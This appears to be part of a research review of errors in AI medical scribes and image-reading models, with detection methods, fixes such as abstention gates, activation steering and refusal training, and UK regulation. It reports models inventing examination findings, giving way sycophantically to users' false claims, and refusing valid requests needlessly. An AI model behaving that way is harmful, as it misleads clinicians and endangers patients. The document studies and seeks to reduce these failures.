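The judges often did not notice the missing fact. One design scored the flawed note lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, for an accuracy of about 0.585 counting ties as half. This test was also easier than practice, where a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, so a flag was almost no help in identifying notes with omissions.

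A judge that starts from the note can check only what the note contains. It could approve every remaining claim in a corrected ramipril draft even if the draft still omitted the date the patient started the drug. Asking the judge to look for omissions, or asking it eight times, helped only a little.

A more effective method reverses the direction of the check. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript, including "started ramipril two months ago", and then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways:

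| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list, with a verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt gives only a score, while the version with separate verdicts shows which fact is missing, so a doctor knows what to look for. The separate verdicts cost about ten times as much ($0.45 per note versus $0.046).

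The separate verdicts are useful only if the software doesn't average them. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average, which was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if any fact graded critical was missing. At the same rate of false alarms, this rule caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging did.

Even the better method misses almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods nearly always fail when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note, as when the allergy section omits a penicillin allergy that the plan mentions. The separate verdicts flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These notes lose less information, but a doctor who reads only the allergy section may still prescribe penicillin.

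Checking from the transcript to the note also does little to reveal inventions, because an invented family history doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital that uses the separate verdicts therefore needs a claim-by-claim check as well. (Comparing a draft with a doctor's own note would not be a safe substitute. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets, every one differed materially from its transcript.)

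The difference between the two kinds of error is convincing, partly because it also appeared with a judge from a second model family. The exact scores are less certain. The eight designs answered without reasoning first, and when the researchers let one of them reason before answering, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. The successful method resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, which could favour it, so they also tested a similar method with independently written prompts, and it did about as well. A physician agreed with the separate verdicts in all ten disagreements the researchers selected, but that physician was one of the paper's authors. The lead researcher works at Composo, which uses an LLM judge in its own evaluations.

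The original thresholds worked poorly on notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a known omission, but also 44.2% of those in which a panel had found no error. After the researchers reset the threshold, these rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the panel missed, but a hospital would still have to set the threshold using its own notes.

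### Changing the input

A claim-by-claim check can miss sycophancy because the transcript contains the doctor's opinion, so a tester has to rerun the model without that opinion, as in the ramipril example. Researchers use this comparison to measure sycophancy over many cases. It is less reliable for flagging a single note, because a model's answer can change by chance. If a model changes its assessment in 10% of identical reruns and in 25% of reruns without the doctor's opinion, only about 15 of every 25 changes are due to the opinion. Running each version several times would help but would take more computation. A change also doesn't show which answer is right, since the doctor may have seen something that the transcript doesn't record. And if the model makes the same mistake without the doctor's opinion, both runs give the same answer and the check misses the error.

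The useful way to test for narrative completion is to remove information. Telephone consultations already lack physical examination findings, because the doctor can't examine the patient by hand. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of them wrote physical examinations into notes for telephone consultations, presenting what patients had said as findings.

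An examination finding in the note from a phone call is stronger evidence of invention than one that is merely missing from a clinic transcript, because a doctor in a clinic may have listened to the chest without speaking. Software that knows the visit was a phone call can simply flag every examination finding. Some flags would be wrong, because a doctor can hear breathlessness over the phone and a patient can read out a temperature. This check can't help with in-person visits.

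With imaging reports, a tester can remove the scan. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran each question with and without its image and sorted the replies as follows:

| Reply without the image | Comparison with the other reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it can't answer or is unsure without the image | Not needed | Not a mirage |
| Gives a confident answer | Same answer in similar words | Mirage-like |
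| Gives a confident answer | Different answer or wording | Ambiguous |

The second row doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Suppose that 80% of a clinic's chest X-rays are normal and that a model always writes a normal report when it has no image. Even if it read every X-ray perfectly, its reports with and without the image would match 80% of the time. Replacing a normal scan with an abnormal one is a better test, because a model that uses the image should change its report. The test can help a hospital assess a system before buying it, but it doesn't show whether the report on a particular patient is right.

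### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried to detect mirages from a model's activations while it had the image. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on two open models with 2 and 32 billion parameters. A probe can appear to work by learning only which topics produce more mirages. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question four times and selected pairs of wordings for the same image in which one gave a mirage-like reply and the other did not.

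The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs from three benchmarks combined, two of them medical. Guessing would get 50%.

| What the classifier used | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Activations with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Difference between activations with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The impressive-looking result in the last row requires running the model twice, and the labels came from comparing the two replies. When the replies are nearly identical, their activations are probably similar too, so the probe may be detecting a similarity that the researchers could already see in the text.

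The probes in the middle row are more relevant to catching mirages in use, because they need only the normal run. They beat the word-based classifier by seven to nine points, so the activations seem to contain some extra information. The gain was larger on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, where the probes reached 75.0% and 72.0%, compared with 61.9% and 59.1% for the word-based classifier. But the labels are only a proxy for mirages, and some "mirage-like" replies may come from a model that did read the image.

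This accuracy is too low for a useful alarm if mirages are rare. Suppose 5 in 100 imaging reports are mirages and a probe classifies both mirages and sound reports correctly 72% of the time. It would flag about four mirages and 27 sound reports, so a radiologist would have to recheck nearly a third of all reports and would still miss about one mirage. A hospital would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models rarely provide.

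## Reducing the errors

Reviewers miss many errors, so it is better to prevent them. In the experiments described earlier, giving the model permission to refuse prevented some errors, and so did adding a one-line caution to the prompt. Other remedies change the model's input, withhold doubtful answers or alter the model itself.

### Supplying the source

Giving a model the patient's record or the relevant guideline should reduce hallucination, because the model depends less on recall, but it can still be sycophantic. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, a hospital discharge summary and asked about a fact in it. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer up to four times. The model accepted the false answer in 570 of 600 conversations,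 although the summary in its prompt contained the right one. Ping and colleagues similarly found that including the right answer in a model's instructions helped little once a user disputed it.

Software that retrieves documents can fetch the wrong ones. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested this with general, non-clinical questions. With no instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered three of ten questions whose supplied text was on topic but lacked the answer. When two sources contradicted each other, it abstained on none of the ten questions. Such conflicts are common in medicine, for example when a discharge letter and a GP's record give different doses. The most useful reply would report both doses and ask which is current.

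Developers can also tell the model to use only the source. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model summarising hospital notes to add no diagnoses or causal explanations and to keep every hedge and negation. A scribe that followed it could not have turned the doctor's remark that a bacterium "can cause ulcers" into "Peptic ulcer disease". The instruction is easy to add, but it would also exclude useful inferences, such as the treatment plan that avoided penicillin. It also does not specify what to write under a heading when the source contains nothing relevant.

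### Linking each sentence to its evidence

A scribe can link each sentence in a note to the passage that supports it, so that the doctor can check the passage without searching the whole transcript. For the woman with the ramipril cough, the links might look like this:

| Draft | Linked passage | What the passage supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Takes ramipril 5 mg daily" | "I started ramipril two months ago" | The drug, but not the dose |
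| "Lungs clear" | None | Nothing |
| "History typical of a chest infection" | "You have a chest infection" | The doctor's diagnosis, but not the claim about the history |

The missing link exposes "Lungs clear" as unsupported. The other two links could do harm, because a doctor may assume that a linked claim has been checked. A link shows only that the software found a related passage, not that the sentence follows from it. For example, "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

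Hintsanen measured how well the supplied text supported an answer, partly by counting how many of the answer's words also appeared in that text. When sources conflicted, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini usually repeated one source's answer, so the words matched. A safeguard that relied partly on this measure let through 70% of those answers.

A second check can test whether the linked passage supports the sentence, but *Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that a strict check treats reasonable clinical inferences as fabrications. Because links run from the note to the transcript, they do not reveal omissions, a weakness Fox and colleagues also found in LLM judges. Links also do little about sycophancy, because a note that repeats a doctor's mistaken opinion can link to the passage where the doctor stated it.

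The source also has to be kept so that later readers can check the notes against it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. This protects privacy, but the next doctor can't follow a link to a deleted recording. Keeping the transcript would help, although it may contain speech recognition errors.

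### Fields for missing information

The most direct remedy for narrative completion is to give the model something true to write when information is missing. A field for the chest examination could offer "normal", "abnormal", "not examined" and "not documented".

Of the last two options, "not examined" means that the doctor did not do the examination, so a scribe should use it only if someone said so, while "not documented" means that the source doesn't mention one. For the woman with the cough, the scribe should choose "not documented". Her doctor knows that she did not listen to the patient's chest and can change the entry to "not examined", so that a colleague who sees the patient next week will know to listen.

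A model might not use the option even if it is available. Asgari and colleagues included a similar option ("not mentioned") in one prompt but did not test its effect separately. A fair test would take versions of the same transcripts with and without the finding, and run each version with and without the option.

Some extra omissions may be acceptable if the model invents fewer findings. Suppose that letting it write "not documented" prevents 25 invented findings in 100 notes but makes it overlook six real ones. A doctor who examined the chest will probably notice "not documented" beside the chest entry. She is much less likely to notice a plausible invented finding, or a real one left out without comment.

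Marking missing information can also clutter the note. If a note says "not documented" 20 times, doctors will probably stop reading the phrase, so it makes sense to limit these fields to information that could change the patient's care. Regulation need not prevent their use in Great Britain. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) lists reminders about potentially missing data as a possible feature of a product that is not a medical device, provided that a clinician reviews the output and the product isn't meant to recommend anything new.

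### Withholding doubtful answers

An abstention threshold blocks an answer if some measure of its reliability is too low. Hintsanen calculates a "support deficit" from three signals, each between 0 and 1:

$$S = 1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}$$

$A$ is the share of three generated answers that agree with the majority. $P$ measures how similar the answer stays when the software rephrases the question, and $C$ is the word overlap with the source. The software abstains if $S$ is above 0.55. Hintsanen calls this check a gate and also instructs the model to abstain when evidence is insufficient. The combined system abstains if either the model or the gate does.

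The first test had 50 questions, ten of which were answerable. The table shows the share of all 50 that each model either answered when it should have abstained or answered wrongly.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each refused one of the ten answerable questions when given the instruction, with or without the gate. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate of such refusals, since one refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

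Hintsanen concludes that the two safeguards complement each other, but the instruction alone did as well as the combination for the two stronger models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced errors from three to two.

The gate made a larger difference in a second test, which had 100 questions and no source text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate added. But every question in this test required abstention, so a program that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The formula also makes refusal very likely when there is no source. $C$ is then zero, and if the three answers all differ, $A$ is 1/3 and $S$ is at least 0.556, whatever $P$ is.

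Stable errors are a more serious problem for medical notes. If a scribe writes "Lungs clear" on every run and after every rewording, $A$ and $P$ are both 1. Even with no support in the transcript, $S$ is only 0.33, so the sentence passes the gate. A model that consistently agrees with the doctor would also pass. Requiring a minimum $C$ for each sentence would stop "Lungs clear", but not the sycophantic answer, since the doctor's opinion is in the transcript.

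The method therefore seems best suited to arbitrary hallucinations that change from run to run. It also requires several generations per answer, and a clinical note would need a separate decision for each statement, because one doubtful dose would not justify blocking the whole note.

### Steering a model away from false claims

Tripathi and colleagues change the model's activations while it writes but leave its trained parameters alone. To find out what to change, they wrote pairs of examples with the same patient record and question but opposite endings. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, a painkiller, and the question is whether the record supports an allergy to naproxen. One ending correctly answers no, and the other wrongly confirms the naproxen allergy.

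They made separate sets of pairs for hallucination and sycophancy, used 140 pairs from each to build the steering, and recorded the output of every attention head as the model read them. They kept heads that distinguished the two endings and whose removal affected the behaviour. For each of these heads, they calculated a direction $v$ in much the same way as the studies of sycophancy described earlier, pointing from the average output for unfaithful endings to the average for faithful ones and scaled to a length of 1. While the model writes, the head's output $h$ becomes

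$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\, s\,\rho\,\sigma\, v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fixed strength of the push, $\sigma$ reflects how much the head's output normally varies, and $\rho$ fades the push after the first few tokens. The gate $s$ is a number from 0 to 1 set by a detector applied to the user's latest message. One detector detects false claims and controls the hallucination directions, and another detects pressure and controls the sycophancy directions. Both gate values should stay near zero for an ordinary question, leaving the model almost unchanged.

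In the published example, a user wrongly claims that a blood result (presumably potassium) was 6.2 mmol/L. The unsteered model accepts this and recommends calcium gluconate, an emergency treatment. The steered model uses the recorded value of 4.2, and its reply states that the drug is not indicated.

The main test used 200 discharge summaries, with three conversations about each. The last row of the table comes from subtraction.

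| Effect of steering | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted for longer | 551 | 487 |
| Gave way sooner | 12 | 48 |
| No difference | 37 | 65 |

"Resisted for longer" includes giving way at the fourth challenge instead of the first, so not all of these cases are complete successes. But in a smaller comparison on ten records, steered MedGemma resisted nearly every challenge, including an appeal to a doctor's authority to which the unsteered version always gave way. Claude Sonnet 5 and o4-mini had perfect scores without steering. The method therefore looks most useful for small models that a hospital runs itself and whose activations it can access.

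On ordinary questions, the hallucination gate opened about 4% of the time and the sycophancy gate about 2%. The steered and unsteered answers were almost identical on automated measures. This is only moderately reassuring, because changing a value from 4.2 to 6.2 barely alters the text but could change the treatment. The reported computing overhead was 1.85× for MedGemma and 1.03× for Gemma.

A steered model might also resist a user who is right. Tripathi and colleagues planted a wrong earlier answer in 100 conversations and had the user ask the model to check the record again. Gemma never rejected what the record supported, and MedGemma rejected it twice. But MedGemma's hallucination gate averaged 0.993 in these conversations, almost its maximum. The gate apparently responds to a user's contradiction whether or not the user is mistaken.

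In that test, the record always contained the right answer, but patients and doctors often know things that aren't in the record. If the woman with the cough says it began before she started ramipril, a model pushed to stay with the record might disregard what she says. Tripathi and colleagues did not test how models respond to true information that is missing from the record.

They also use "hallucination" narrowly. In their pressure tests, the user supplies the false claim for both behaviours, so the results show that steering helps a model reject a user's false claims. The tests provide little evidence about whether steering would stop an AI scribe from inventing a dose or filling in "Lungs clear" unprompted.

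### What separate directions show

Tripathi and colleagues scored how separate the two behaviours were inside each model, from 0 to 100. MedGemma scored 97.6 and Gemma 85.7 for separation between the attention heads involved. They scored 79.3 and 50.0 for whether steering one behaviour left the other unchanged. Averaging these scores with two geometric measures gave 87.0 for MedGemma and 77.3 for Gemma. The average overstates Gemma's separation, because the steering test matters most as a measure of actual effects, and Gemma's two controls clearly interfered with each other in that test.

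Directions at nearly right angles are also weak evidence on their own, because two random directions would usually be nearly at right angles too. Each direction in MedGemma's heads consists of 256 numbers, and two random directions of that size typically have a cosine similarity only about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, above or below zero.

The steering results show that a developer can reduce one behaviour partly independently of the other, at least in MedGemma and with these prompts. They don't show that hallucination and sycophancy have separate causes. The sycophancy examples were conversations with several turns, so the steering directions may partly reflect that format. As with the different kinds of sycophancy, the two behaviours could still share an origin in training. Testing for separate causes would require changing the training and seeing which behaviour changes.

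### Training image-reading models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues changed the training to reduce mirages, using a two-stage method called TIDE. First, the part of the model that connects images to language learns to pick the right image for a question from five candidates. Then the language part trains on each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. It learns to answer when it has the right image and decline in the other three cases.

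The TIDE experiments covered ten models, some trained more than once with different random starting conditions, for 15 versions in all. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases where it was blank or wrong. After training, they did so in 2.9% to 18.1% of such cases. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

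| Image supplied | Result measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method works least well when the model receives a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The trained model still answered about a quarter of such questions as if the image were the right one. Hospitals may need the method most in these cases. Blank images are the easiest case, and ordinary software can often detect a blank or missing file before the model runs.

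The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that also had the highest rate of needless refusals, rejecting 44.3% of questions with valid images. Another run of the same model refused only 6.2% of these questions but had a mirage rate of 13.5%. Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to 10.3%.

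The value of this training depends on how often images are invalid. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 requests, ten of them with invalid images split equally among the three kinds. Based on the averages in the table, training would prevent three or four mirages and cause about 120 more needless refusals. That might be acceptable if a radiologist only has to confirm the scan after a refusal, but not if the refusal delays an urgent report.

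Simpler methods reduce mirages about as well as TIDE but give fewer correct answers. When instructed to abstain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 7.0% but refused 38.0% of valid images. Using a separate program to check whether the image matched the question gave the same 6.0% mirage rate as the TIDE-trained model and slightly fewer refusals of valid images (25.8% compared with 29.2%). But the TIDE-trained model correctly answered 45.4% of the questions with valid images, compared with 38.4% for the model with the separate check.

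The training examples with blank and wrong images probably account for most of the reduction in mirages. Training on refusing unanswerable questions in general, without such images, left the mirage rate at 77.3%. The first stage may add little. Used alone, it made mirages more common in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the second stage alone did about as well as the full method. The low mirage rate described earlier came from the second stage alone. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the second stage alone across all ten models, so it is unclear whether the others need both stages.

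The improvement extended to kinds of image left out of training and to a separate benchmark, but it does not necessarily extend to other kinds of missing information. Teaching a model not to invent a comparison with an earlier scan would presumably require training examples in which that scan is missing, and an AI scribe would need transcripts with missing examinations. The same approach seems promising for both, but these results concern images.

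### Official guidance on checking and reporting

No remedy removes all the errors, so health services still rely on clinicians to check the text. NHS England and the MHRA issued new guidance on ambient scribes on 29 July 2026. NHS England's applies to England, and the MHRA's covers medical devices in Great Britain.

Clinicians are accountable for what a scribe adds to the record. NHS England says they must check the notes every time they use a scribe, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any errors before filing. It also recommends labelling text written with a scribe's help. MHRA (2026) says its guidance does not change the clinician's responsibility for verification.

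NHS England tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, train staff and audit the notes. Organisations should also collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), the two bodies ask boards to make sure staff know how to report incidents and the organisation considers automation bias. Contracts should also let the organisation audit compliance and address performance problems, including when the supplier updates the model.

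Audits matter because incident reports include only the errors that people notice. Audits need to be fairly large. If an audit of 100 notes finds no major error, the true rate could still be about 3%. An update to the model may make earlier results unreliable. If clinicians delete recordings as soon as they approve the notes, auditors will have to take their samples before that.

NHS England directs safety concerns to local incident systems, which feed the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. Organisations should also report concerns about medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Manufacturers must by law monitor their devices after sale.

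Many scribes fall outside that duty. Under the MHRA guidance, a product is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A product intended to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests without review, is a medical device. NHS England updated its guidance on the same day, partly to align with the MHRA's, but under one passage, summarisation by generative AI is still likely to make a product a medical device. This could confuse a hospital trying to follow both.

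The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that classification depends too much on how a company markets its product, and that more responsibility will fall on clinicians and hospitals. The MHRA's examples support the first point, since they include two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a medical device only because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes. The MHRA answers that the law defines a device by its intended purpose and that the guidance does not change the law.

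The second point is also fair. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates similarly complain that the decision relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess. But the previous rule may have offered less protection than critics of the decision imply. NHS suppliers had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest class, and only higher classes require outside certification.

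The MHRA also tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first and to treat warnings as the weakest protection. A "not documented" field follows that principle better than a reminder to check the note. But for scribes that are not medical devices, a hospital may have to demand such features when it buys the product.

The rules may change again. On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists stronger monitoring after sale and a culture of safety reporting among the priorities for the next year, but notes that the government's response does not immediately change the law.
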